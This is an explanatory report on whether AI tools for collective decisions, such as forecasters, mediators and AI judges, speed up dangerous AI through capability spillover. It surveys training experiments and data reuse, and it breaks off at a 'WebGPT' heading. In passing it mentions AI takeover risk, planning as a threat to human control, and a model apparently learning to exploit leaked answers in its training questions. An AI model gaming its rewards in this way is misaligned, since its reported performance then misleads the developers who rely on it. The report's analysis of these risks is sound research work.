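# Can AI tools for better collective decisions speed up dangerous AI?

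## The tools, the worry and where it comes from

AI decision-making tools help people or institutions make better collective decisions. Epistemic tools, such as fact checkers and forecasting systems, help people find out what is true or likely. Coordination tools, such as AI mediators, negotiation aids and systems that verify treaty compliance, help parties reach or keep agreements. Most of these tools run on large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots.

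A small group of researchers wants AI tools for better collective decisions to be available early, because they expect advanced AI to force governments and companies into hard decisions at short notice. But these tools rely on the same technology that creates the danger. Work that makes a model better at forecasting might also make it more capable in ways its builders didn't want. This report uses "spillover" to mean any gain in general or dangerous AI capability that comes from work with another aim. If the spillover is large, a project meant to help society cope with powerful AI could reduce the time society has to prepare.

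### A forecaster and a mediator

Suppose a health ministry has to decide in September how many hospital beds to hold free for the winter. An official asks a forecasting system how likely it is that flu admissions in the north will pass last year's peak before the end of January. The system searches news and surveillance reports, works out how often admissions passed the previous year's peak in comparable seasons, adjusts for what differs this year, and returns a probability with its reasons. The official can then ask how far the probability would fall if vaccination started three weeks earlier. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes both functions in *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a catalogue of possible tools. One is a search-like query that returns an estimate as good as a top human forecaster's, and the other is scenario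 planning on demand. The ministry should care most about calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. If the system is well calibrated, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the ministry can check this once the outcomes of enough forecasts are known.

Another tool is an AI mediator, which Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes for groups of 3 to 300 people. It might be used by farmers, anglers and a conservation group who have fought for years over how much water to take from a river. The system reads the background documents and holds a short private conversation with each participant. It then maps the main considerations and the points of agreement and disagreement, and researches missing facts where they matter. It also identifies whose input is most likely to change its understanding of the dispute.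 Then it drafts a statement, collects complaints and redrafts until the text has the broadest support it can find. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediation system from 2024, already does a version of this, and Forethought reports that its participants benefited from it.

People make the decisions in both cases. The ministry sets the number of beds, and the river groups can refuse to sign. But the forecaster has to be good at predicting the effects of an action, and the mediator has to be good at predicting what people will accept and at putting it into words. These skills are also useful well outside health policy and water disputes.

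### Why people want the tools early

The case for speed rests on differential technology development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before risky ones. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose that research funders and regulators look across a whole portfolio of technologies for places where changing the relative timing would reduce a specific risk. Their model is climate policy, where advancing low-emission technology curbs the harm from older technology. The approach requires people to be able to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives. They find that both are possible in some cases.

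Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter that builds on that paper, that people could have invented vaccines before long sea voyages began, which would have spared the New World massive pandemics. His clearest present-day example is encryption. Mature quantum computers will break nearly all the codes now in use, so government agencies and companies are working to have resistant codes in place before those computers arrive.

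Sandberg also warns that the approach works best when the protective technology acts directly on the problem, as a vaccine does, and worse with general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and can be both good and bad. Language models are among the most general-purpose technologies, and decision-making tools are usually built on the kind of model whose progress the plan treats as the risk. Building a better forecasting model might therefore also speed up that progress.

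Supporters still think it is worth trying to get these tools sooner. 80,000 Hours' career profile, *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, illustrates the lag between an invention and its use with the mRNA vaccines for Covid-19, which came in late 2020 although the technology behind them was ready in the mid-2000s. According to Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), outside effort might bring an obviously profitable application forward by only weeks or months, and a neglected one by many months or even years. Supporters argue that even weeks could matter, because AI is advancing fast enough that a small speed-up could change which of two capabilities arrives first. In 80,000 Hours' example, verification tools arrive a few months sooner, in time for companies or states to agree on safety commitments before the dangerous systems exist.

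In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden thinks most of the risk of AI takeover comes from avoidable mistakes by people who do not want that outcome and underestimate its likelihood. His own probability of a takeover would fall by more than half if he knew that people would hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. He offers no model to support this estimate, but it explains why someone who fears AI would want to build AI tools that improve people's judgement.

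### Three harms that people run together

The broadest worry is that a project makes powerful AI in general arrive sooner. Its methods might raise general capability, making models better at most tasks at once, or its success might attract money and talent. 80,000 Hours describes how added knowledge, hype and investment could bring artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) sooner and leave less time to prepare. The original tool's purpose makes no difference to how much time is lost.

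A project could also strengthen one dangerous capability while the general pace of AI progress stays the same. A dangerous capability is an ability that raises the risk of catastrophe, such as long-range strategic planning, manipulation or automated AI research. Forecasting is the standard example. 80,000 Hours says that systems that are great at forecasting might boost AI planning, and it regards AI systems that excel at planning as a threat to human control. Choosing between plans requires comparing what would happen under each, so a model that predicts consequences very well already has one part of a good planner. The river mediator raises a similar question, since a system that has learned which wording a hostile group will sign has learned something about how to influence people. A model could improve in this way without looking more advanced on general tests, so anyone who watched only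 for general progress would miss it.

Deliberate misuse of the finished tool is a separate problem. Forethought warns that confidential coordination systems could help with price-setting, crime rings and even coup plots. Its 2025 article adds that tools for making binding commitments could let one side extort another through credible threats, or could lock humanity into choices before it is wise enough to make them. 80,000 Hours guesses that malicious actors are uncommon, that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or a failure to agree, and that the tools will therefore prevent more harm than they enable. It also wants wide access, so that no single group gains a dangerous lead. The guess seems more plausible for fact checkers than for coordination tools, because a few firms that coordinate better can hurt everyone else without being unusually malicious. Access rules and product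 design can address misuse, but they do little about spillover. Spillover can happen even if every ministry uses its forecaster responsibly, or if none uses it at all but the training method has already spread to other developers. The question of whether these tools speed up dangerous AI is therefore about general acceleration and particular dangerous capabilities, not misuse.

### The layers at which a builder can work

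"Building a forecasting tool" can mean anything from training a new model to persuading officials to use a web page. The risk of spillover depends heavily on what kind of work a project involves.

| Layer | What the builder does | The ministry's forecaster | The river mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Trains a large general model on text from scratch | A model that has read nothing written after a chosen year, so that researchers can test it on events since | Seldom needed; builders start from an existing model |
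| Post-training | Trains an existing model further, to shape its skills and behaviour | Rewards for probabilities that prove accurate | Rewards for drafts that all sides endorse |
| Data and benchmarks | Collects examples, or writes tests that score systems | Thousands of dated questions with known answers | Records of past negotiations; mock disputes with a clear success and failure |
| Scaffold | Writes ordinary software that gives the model steps, tools and data | Search first, then past frequencies, then an average of several estimates | Interviews, then the map of the dispute, then drafts and redrafts |
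| Interface | Designs what users see and do | A screen with the estimate, the reasons and the past record | A chat window and a page for objections |
| Adoption | Gets institutions to trust the tool and use it | Training for officials; a rule that bed planning starts from a forecast | A water authority that agrees to consider the text |

Most of this division follows the levers in Forethought's 2025 article, which lists data, scaffolding and post-training, and obstacles outside AI such as poor interfaces and weak demand. Forethought also names a lever that applies across the layers, which is getting companies and governments to spend computing power on these applications rather than others.

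Finnveden's essay contains an example of spillover at the level of the base model. To find out which methods work for very long-range forecasts, researchers would like a model trained without any information from the past hundred years, so that they could ask it about the twentieth century and check the answers. That would mean pre-training (the first, large-scale round of training) mostly on synthetic data, which is text that other models write. Finnveden advocates epistemic tools, but he advises against working on how to do this well, partly because he thinks the technique would be very useful for AI capabilities in general and partly because he expects capabilities researchers to explore it without help.

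Data and benchmarks are harder to classify. A set of forecasting questions doesn't change any model by itself, but Forethought recommends benchmarks because they speed up progress on whatever they measure. They give developers a target and can allow fast automated learning, like that of AlphaGo, which trained by playing against itself and beat the best human Go players. If a benchmark is public, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general models) can use it too.

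Further down the table, the builder works on what surrounds the model without changing the model itself. A scaffold gives the model a procedure to follow, and a competitor who wants the benefit has to copy the procedure. A clearer screen for ministry officials doesn't make the model more capable. But the layers do feed into one another. If thousands of officials use the forecaster, someone could later train a model on their questions and the eventual outcomes.

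### How the argument developed

The written debate over these tools is recent and mostly comes from people who favour building them. In an August 2024 essay, Finnveden calls for AI with high epistemic abilities relative to its other abilities, especially the dangerous ones. He contrasts "understanding", which covers forecasting, policy development, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, with "building", which covers coding, AI research, biological research and robotics, and gives reasons to think that one can advance without the other. Builders usually get quicker feedback from experiments and can rely more on precise mathematical models, and their problems split more neatly into specialised parts. Understanding requires drawing on messy evidence from many fields and correcting for political bias. Finnveden grants exceptions to each of these differences, and he only suspects that favouring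 understanding is good. His distinction is also less reassuring about planning than about general acceleration, because he counts geopolitical strategy as understanding, while lists of dangerous capabilities commonly include long-range strategic planning.

Forethought's March 2025 article extended the case to coordination tools and made it much more ambitious. It suggested that around 30% of people working on existential risk should already focus on accelerating helpful AI applications, which also include automated safety research. It discussed the worry about speeding up AI only in an appendix. 80,000 Hours drew extensively on the article for its own profile but was more cautious. It called the field immature and asked for perhaps a few hundred more people. Its profile treats general acceleration and the boost to planning as a single objection.

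A later article, Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, considers what happens when AI systems do much of the development work themselves. It predicts that anyone willing to spend enough computing power will be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly. Computing power, public trust and reliable ways to tell whether a tool's answers are true would then be scarce. The article names four risks: tools that subtly steer people away from the truth, misplaced trust that becomes hard to undo, a concentration of power among those with the best tools, and the decay of people's own reasoning. It does not list the faster arrival of dangerous AI. That omission makes some sense if one assumes rapid automated research, but it means the article adds nothing to what earlier texts said about that worry.

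Opinions on the size of the effect range from negligible to disqualifying. 80,000 Hours expects any contribution to AI hype to be "very insignificant" beside the billions already going into AGI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, expect tools at the edge of AI progress, such as automated negotiation, to have very little net effect on timelines. They separate these from applications such as automated research in one field, which might help to automate research in another, and think any resulting speed-up should count as a downside. The strictest position is that accelerating any AI application leaves less time before transformative AI and so worsens the odds of handling it well. On this view, all capability work does some harm, whatever its purpose. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that there is no consensus and that one answer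 may not satisfy everyone. Part of the disagreement is about values and strategy. Another part is about the factual question of whether a model that gets better at forecasting or judging also gets better at anything else, and none of these texts reports a test of it.

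## Does training a model to forecast or judge well improve its other abilities?

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and it uses largely the same ones to estimate flu admissions as to correct a computer program. Most of the experiments below post-train a model with a form of reinforcement learning in which it answers the same question several times and an automatic grader scores each answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make answers that scored above the average for that question more likely. Because nothing in this procedure limits the changes to forecasting, training on one task can improve performance on another, which researchers call transfer, or damage it, which they call forgetting.

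How much training in forecasting or judgment improves a model's other abilities depends on what the model learns. Learning how flu seasons usually unfold would do little to help it write software, but learning to look for a second explanation before settling on an answer could help with almost any task. Training could also make the model's stated confidence more accurate without making more of its answers correct.

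Some apparent gains come from training that brings out a skill the model already had but seldom used. Finnveden, in his Forethought essay, expects work on forecasting and strategic analysis to produce a mixture of new capability and better access to old capability. Better access is less worrying, because a frontier developer that already trains its models heavily has probably brought out many of those skills by other means.

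### Understanding and building

Finnveden hopes that projects can advance "understanding" ahead of "building" because the two differ in feedback, mathematical precision, specialisation and political bias. He infers that different methods will suit each kind of work, so a project might advance one more than the other. Even if he is right about methods, training a model to be better at understanding might also make it better at building.

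The argument from feedback is somewhat weaker now than when Finnveden wrote. A programmer can run code and see at once whether it works, while a forecaster may wait a year for the outcome. But researchers can ask a model about events that happened after its training data ends and score its answers immediately, as they would for a maths problem. Finnveden also recommended having AI systems write and resolve forecasting questions in bulk. The better these methods work, the more forecasting practice resembles the training that developers already use for maths and code.

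His point about mathematics suggests that a model which practises weighing evidence should improve more at science questions than at calculation. Specialisation supports arguments on both sides. Many technical problems can be solved with narrow expertise, whereas forecasting a trade war takes economics, law and some sense of the people involved. But a model that gets better at combining these has improved at something close to general competence. His clearest example is political bias, since learning to discount a partisan source should do very little for a model's programming.

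Many advances in AI forecasting are simply better language models, which shows that general ability helps forecasting. A sceptic could therefore argue that no clear line divides progress in AI forecasting from progress that makes language models better general reasoners. But a project that trains a forecaster causes spillover only if learning to forecast also improves the model's general ability. A correlation between forecasting scores and general scores across models can't show whether it does. To find out, someone has to train a model to forecast and then test it on something else.

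### A forecaster trained on the news

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a forecasting model called OpenForecaster. They drew its training questions from about 248,000 English-language articles that five news outlets, including Forbes and the Hindustan Times, published between June 2023 and April 2025. Prediction markets, the usual source, offer too few questions, and most of those have yes-or-no answers, so a model that reasons badly still has a 50% chance of a reward.

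One language model wrote up to three questions from each article, with some background, a deadline and a short answer copied from the text. A second model removed questions that the article didn't clearly answer, chose the best remaining one and rewrote it to remove hints, because over 40% of the chosen questions contained their own answer. After further filtering, 52,183 questions remained from about 745,000 drafts. The process cost roughly $2,200. A typical question is which US state will be the first to require the Ten Commandments in public classrooms (answer: Louisiana). When the team trained the model on 30,000 unfiltered questions instead, it got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to exploit the leaked answers.

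The main model was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, in the version that reasons in writing before it answers. The team also used the 4-billion version and trained small models from Meta (Llama) and Google (Gemma) on the same data. For each question, the model could read up to five extracts from a fixed news archive, all published at least a month before the event's resolution date. Live search would have been riskier because publishers update old articles, and the updates can reveal the outcome.

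For the final test, the team wrote 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, drawing on five news outlets that had supplied none of the training data. OpenForecaster got 33% of the questions right. It beat GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI about fifteen times its size, on a score that combines accuracy and calibration, but several larger models gave more correct answers. On a smaller set of questions from the Guardian, accuracy rose by almost 12 percentage points on world news and didn't change on sport, though there were only 20 world-news questions and 37 on sport.

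The team tested for spillover by giving the model three sets of questions unrelated to the news, this time with no extracts to read: SimpleQA (short factual questions), MMLU-Pro (exam questions from many subjects) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). Its calibration improved on all three, so practice in judging the news had also made its stated confidence more reliable in other subjects, including science. Chandak and colleagues claim transfer for calibration only. They chart accuracy on general benchmarks in an appendix, but neither their abstract nor their conclusion reports a gain in accuracy on them.

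Better calibration alone is a much weaker spillover than better accuracy. If a model solves the same problems as before but now reports 60% confidence in a shaky answer instead of 95%, it is more useful to a ministry but not much more capable. The team hopes for broader gains, and suggests in its conclusion that training forecasters at larger scale may improve how models seek information and update on evidence, which it counts among the long-standing challenges in developing general intelligence.

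Their own test of whether the model's probabilities for long-range questions contradicted one another gives only mixed support for that hope. Contradictions fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on another according to the detailed results, but by 44% and 19% according to the main text. Training made the model far better at handling the probability of "A and B", but worse at making the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. General progress in reasoning about probability should have improved both.

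### The Brier score as a reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and bluffing costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and change the reward to

R = C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. Suppose the model's answers to some kind of question are right 60% of the time:

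- If it states 90%, it earns 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, an average of 0.27.
- If it states 60%, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, an average of 0.36.

The model therefore gets a higher average reward when it states its confidence honestly. That reward equals the square of its chance of being right (0.6² = 0.36), so the model can also increase it by finding answers that are more likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that both incentives hold in general.

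This reward does discourage guessing on hard questions. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns only 0.01 on average (the square of 0.1), hardly more than declining to guess. When Chandak and colleagues tried this reward, their model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. They then counted correctness a second time, which raises the average for that guess to 0.11 without changing the confidence that earns the most. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Rewarding correctness alone was worse for calibration, and the resulting model did worse on the combined score than one that put zero confidence in every answer.

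Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an older Alibaba model with 7 billion weights. In one experiment, they trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They often removed a necessary paragraph, so the model had to answer on incomplete evidence. In another experiment, they trained it on 15,000 maths problems. They then tested each model on several datasets it had not trained on. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so 0.40 means the model's confidence was off by an average of 40 percentage points.

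| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Accuracy, unseen tasks | Calibration error, trained task | Calibration error, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA experiment: untrained base model | 39.7% | 53.3% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness reward only | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier term | 62.1% | 56.2% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Maths experiment: untrained base model | 56.1% | 47.8% | 0.39 | 0.45 |
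| Maths, correctness reward only | 72.9% | 52.5% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Maths, with Brier term | 72.7% | 50.9% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training on HotpotQA raised accuracy by 23 points on that task and by less than one point elsewhere. Training with the Brier term raised accuracy elsewhere by about 3 points, which Damani and colleagues treat as too small to count as an improvement. Calibration carried over much better, and calibration error on unseen tasks fell by nearly half in both experiments. This gain came mostly from changes to the model's weights rather than from the instructions. When the researchers told the conventionally trained HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on unseen tasks fell only from 0.46 to 0.39.

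However, better calibration can improve a model's capability if the developer pays for extra computation. The developer can have the model answer the same question many times and count each answer as a vote, weighted by the model's stated confidence in it. Damani and colleagues found that this weighted vote was right more often than a simple majority vote across seven datasets.

Developers may also get some of this calibration without forecasting research. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models with 14 and 32 billion weights, and the much larger DeepSeek-R1. A 32-billion-weight model given extra reinforcement learning in maths had a calibration error of 0.07 on logic puzzles, compared with 0.15 for the model it started from. On obscure facts it remained badly overconfident, with an error above 0.6. It declined to answer only 63 factual questions, while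 an ordinary chat model of the same size declined 2,492.

The result for logic puzzles conflicts with the table, where training on correctness alone made calibration on unseen tasks worse. The table is better evidence about the effect of the reward itself, because Damani and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, while Zeng and colleagues compared finished products, which may differ in other ways. But the finished products are closer to what developers build. If developers' ordinary training already improves calibration, a forecasting project adds less.

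### What maths training carries over

Accuracy can transfer too, and the best evidence comes from mathematics. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 released reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well in maths, the gains had not transferred to other fields. The training method seemed to explain the difference, so they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the same maths problems with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated worked solutions from a stronger model, and separately with reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and earned a reward when the answer was right.

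Reinforcement learning roughly doubled the maths average, from 27.7% to 53.8%. It also raised the score on GPQA-Diamond from 42.6% to 57.7%, on a coding test from 29.7% to 40.6%, and on a planning test from 10.7% to 65.4%. The score on a set of medical exam questions rose by less than 3 points. Imitation harmed other abilities much more. The version trained to copy long written reasoning fell to 21.9% in coding, and its score for following instructions dropped from 69.2% to 42.3%.

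Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the models' internal activity far less than imitation did. Many of the words that reinforcement learning made more or less likely were connectives such as "But" and "So". This fits the idea that the model had learned ways of arguing and checking itself, which are useful outside mathematics.

The jump in planning seems inflated, though. Training started from a base model with no post-training. Such a model can fail a test because it doesn't give answers in the expected form, and almost any practice with questions and answers may fix that. The imitating models also reached about 69% on the planning test, even as their coding got worse. On the other three reasoning tests, the average relative gain was about 26%, which is real transfer but far smaller than the 176% gain in maths, the trained subject. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via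 Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports an even smaller effect, with maths-only reinforcement learning leaving scores in general logic and coding level or slightly higher.

Training a model to give well-supported answers is closer to what decision-making tools need. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a judge model graded a model's answers to technical questions against a list of criteria. After training on these grades, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a four-option science test, rose from 24% to 32%, while its scores on two maths benchmarks rose by about 1 and 3 points. This roughly fits Finnveden's distinction, since practice in coordinating facts and evidence helped more with science than with calculation. But the model's starting score on GPQA-Diamond was no better than random guessing, which would get 25%. On the easier maths benchmark, it started at 84.5% and had little room to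 improve.

### Where transfer breaks down

Even within forecasting, skill at one type of question doesn't always transfer to another. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on open-ended questions, it got no better at yes-or-no questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Training only on yes-or-no questions barely helped with open-ended ones, and the team ended up training on a mix of both. In *FutureWorld* (2026), by contrast, agents trained on yes-or-no questions about upcoming events improved in most subject areas, and the paper reports that the skill extends to multiple-choice and numerical predictions. It attributes this to a general improvement in gathering information and reasoning, but the tests it cites for that are themselves forecasting questions.

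The gains from training a model to forecast may be narrow because they consist largely of quick judgement. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster, a family of models trained to forecast. When they forced a 32-billion-parameter version to answer before writing any reasoning, its eventual answer and confidence were already mostly set. The written reasoning improved accuracy by a small but real amount. Finnveden similarly expected models to make short-range forecasts using heuristics that are hard to put into words. Skill at predicting next month's news helps a health ministry plan hospital beds, but it probably does little for a model's programming ability.

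Sarfati and colleagues also found that the 8-billion-parameter version was still overconfident after its training. They got much better calibration from a small separate classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether the answer is right. In two other models, they did this without changing any weights. A builder who mainly wants trustworthy probabilities could use this method instead of training that might also improve the model's other abilities.

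How similar two tasks look may be a poor guide to whether training on one improves the other. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to work backwards from the output of a small text-processing function to inputs that could have produced it. On new functions of the same difficulty, the model was right about 90% of the time and worked through the function's structure step by step in 85% of cases. On three harder versions of the task, it used this method less than half the time and often tried every possibility until it ran out of space. Its accuracy on the hardest version was 6%.

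Pang and Wang fixed this by mixing in functions that have only one possible input for each output. These looked less like the hard test, which asks for several solutions, and were not clearly more difficult. Yet the model then used step-by-step derivation almost twice as often on the harder versions and did much better on them. So a skill can fail to transfer to a similar task, and training on a less similar one can restore it. We therefore can't assume that a forecasting project is safe just because its questions look nothing like AI research, or unsafe just because forecasting and AI research both need reasoning.

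Small choices in the training procedure can matter just as much. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained an agent on simulated household chores and tested it on a simulated shopping site. The agent completed 30.5% of the shopping tasks if it had reasoned step by step during training, and 1.0% if it had not. So two teams could train models on the same data and affect their other abilities by very different amounts.

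### From small models to the frontier

The controlled experiments involve models with 7 to 14 billion weights. At 7 or 8 billion, training for honest confidence improves calibration on unrelated questions and changes accuracy by a few points where researchers report it. At 14 billion, reinforcement learning in maths produces larger gains in science and coding, but the training started from a base model with no earlier post-training. None of these studies shows that forecasting practice makes a model better at coding or AI research.

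The effect could well be smaller for a frontier model, because its developer has already put it through extensive reinforcement learning, which may have taught it whatever general habits it could learn from 50,000 forecasting questions. But the effect could also be larger. Chandak and colleagues found that forecasting scores kept improving as they enlarged the training set, and a large developer could generate far more questions than they did. A larger model might also learn general lessons from the same data that an 8-billion-parameter model misses. We can't tell from studies of small models whether the effect would be larger or smaller overall.

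Another limitation is the choice of tests. Science exam questions and logic puzzles are a reasonable check on general capability, but they provide little evidence about dangerous capabilities such as manipulation or automated AI research.

The experiments also compare a trained model with the same model before training, which overstates a project's effect when the computing power would otherwise go to other training. A developer that does less forecasting training will probably do more training on maths or code, and maths training already has the better record of improving other skills. A fairer experiment would train one copy of a well-trained model on forecasting questions and another on the usual maths and code, using the same amount of computation, and compare them on programming and research tasks. This is practical for 8-billion-parameter models, since the final OpenForecaster run took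 about 1,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips and the team has released its data and code.

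## When others reuse the data, methods and benchmarks

Even if the ministry's forecaster never does anything except forecast, its builders may still have helped a frontier developer. They had to collect data, work out a training method and find a way to score answers, and other people can apply all of these to a much larger model.

Several things have to happen before work on these tools speeds up AI in general. The builders have to publish what they made or take the know-how to a new employer. A frontier developer has to think the work is worth using, and it has to still work on the developer's much larger models. Finally, the developer must not have been about to get the same thing some other way. If it would have had an equivalent method three months later, the work gives it only three months' extra use of the method.

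Researchers in this field almost always publish their work, but the steps after publication are much less certain. For example, in *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting agent on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket, and released the questions and the training environment for others to reuse.

### Forecasting questions as training tasks

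In his Forethought essay, Finnveden imagined how AI systems could write and resolve forecasting questions in bulk. One model would write questions about the next day's newspaper, another would forecast the answers, and a third would score the forecasts against the paper once it came out. He wanted the questions for both testing and training. His main concern was that the models of 2024 might not be good enough to make this easy.

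Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, started with 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and had a language model with web access turn them into 14,073 questions. One asked whether Bulgaria would have at least eight F-16 Block 70 fighter jets in the country by the end of 2025. Other AI agents removed questions that were trivial, ambiguous or hard to resolve automatically, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed. In January 2026, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the outcomes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 settled their disagreements. A human expert checked 100 of the results and found four errors. Careful checking took an average of 13 minutes per question, so a person would have needed about 325 hours for the full set.

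Bosse and colleagues built this system mainly for evaluation, with funding from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. They therefore wanted questions on which more capable models score better. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134 (lower is better), against 0.179 for the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training tasks need the same property, because reinforcement learning can improve a model's research and judgement if doing them well reliably earns a better score.

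Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, used a similar pipeline to train a model. They generated 5,120 questions from news published before a cutoff date and had Gemini 2.5 Flash determine the outcomes from later sources. They then trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on these questions, giving it a higher reward the more probability it had assigned to the correct outcome. Its Brier score on human-written Metaculus questions improved from 0.247 to 0.179. A Qwen model seven times its size, without this training, scored 0.211. Turtel and colleagues published the data, the trained weights and the platform that generates the questions.

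Frontier developers have an obvious use for such a platform, which would extend the training they already do on maths and code to politics, business and law. The news supplies new questions every day, and developers can also use synthetic ones, which made up 90,000 of the 100,000 training questions in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). The wait for an answer can be short. The questions written for *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) resolved within three to seven days, and *FutureWorld* describes an environment that keeps producing questions and returning rewards as the outcomes come in. Builders can also use one event several times by asking for a forecast on different dates. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) got 3,965 training tasks from 1,028 events this way.

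A model learns less from each of these tasks than from a maths problem, though. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by only 0.01 on average, while luck typically shifts the gap by about 0.09 on any single question. It takes roughly 340 questions of this kind before the better forecaster's expected lead is twice the typical effect of luck. A model can also learn bad habits from the questions. About 71% of those in Bosse and colleagues' set resolved to "no", and questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always did, so a model could earn a good reward just by learning that institutions rarely act that quickly.

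A fixed set of published questions also loses value once developers move to base models whose training data already covers the events, as Chandak and colleagues point out. The pipeline doesn't have this problem, so others can reuse it for longer than the questions if it is published.

So far, the documented reuse is among forecasting researchers. Ye and colleagues, at Georgia Tech and Amazon, adopted a change to the standard training algorithm that Chandak and colleagues had also used. They stopped dividing each reward by the spread of rewards for the same question, because they show that this can push a model towards reporting the wrong probabilities. But researchers studying how to train models to reason had proposed the same change in 2025, which suggests that a frontier developer wouldn't have needed forecasting research to find it. There's no public evidence that a frontier developer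 has used automatically written forecasting questions in a major training run, but developers disclose little about their training data, so this is only weak evidence that none has.

Finnveden's advice makes the problem harder to avoid. He tells builders to choose projects that get better as computing power grows and to skip those industry will pursue anyway. This makes sense if the aim is a lasting improvement in forecasting. But methods that improve with computing power are the ones a frontier developer can scale up, and publishing a method saves industry the most time when industry has been neglecting it.

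### A judge in place of an answer key

Many questions that matter to a ministry, such as whether an argument in a policy paper is sound, are never settled by later events the way forecasts are. A tool for these questions needs a model that can read an answer and estimate how likely it is to be right. Frontier developers want the same kind of model to train other models on tasks that have no answer key.

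Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested whether such a judge can train another model. They work at FuturixAI, which built the judge, a 26-billion-parameter model trained for general decision-making. The judge reads a problem and a proposed answer, then estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Models tend to favour an option because of its position in a list, so Agnihotri and Kapoor asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. They then corrected the judge's over- or underconfidence using 1,024 graded answers written by other models.

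The student was a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 5,584 maths problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor repeated the training with different rewards and kept everything else the same. Because Qwen models sometimes improve at maths even when the rewards are random, they assigned the rewards in one run by coin flip.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on 500 other maths problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
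| Coin flips | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge, from the same base model | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

FuturixAI's judge trained the student as well as the answer key did, although it had no access to the correct answers. The coin-flip run shows that not just any reward would have worked. FuturixAI's judge was also much better calibrated during training than the ordinary judge, with an error of 0.074 against 0.141, but the student trained with it did better only by a margin within the noise. The experiment therefore supports the claim that judges can replace answer keys in maths, but doesn't show that research on calibration makes them better at it.

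The judge did less well on hard problems. When the student trained only on 1,758 problems that it usually got wrong, it reached 74.1% with the judge and 75.3% with the answer key. That gap could be due to chance, but Agnihotri and Kapoor treat it as a real shortfall because the judge had become overconfident. On average, it gave the student's answers a 28% chance of being right, but only 17% were.

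The study has other limitations. The company was testing its own product, it ran each kind of training only once, and it trained the student only on maths, where answer keys already exist. In a separate test on code, answers that the judge rated above 90% were right only 74% of the time. The judge was also about fifteen times larger than the student, so much of the benefit may have come from a strong model teaching a weak one. A frontier developer training its best model wouldn't have a judge that much larger.

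AI developers clearly want better judges. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that the Chinese developers of DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 all use models as judges in training, but none reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated. They also note that the Kimi K2 team lists better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work. FuturixAI has released its judge for anyone to use, and a developer could plausibly adopt it or a similar epistemic tool. But these companies built judges because they needed them for training, and they would presumably keep improving them even if nobody worked on epistemic tools.

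### WebGPT

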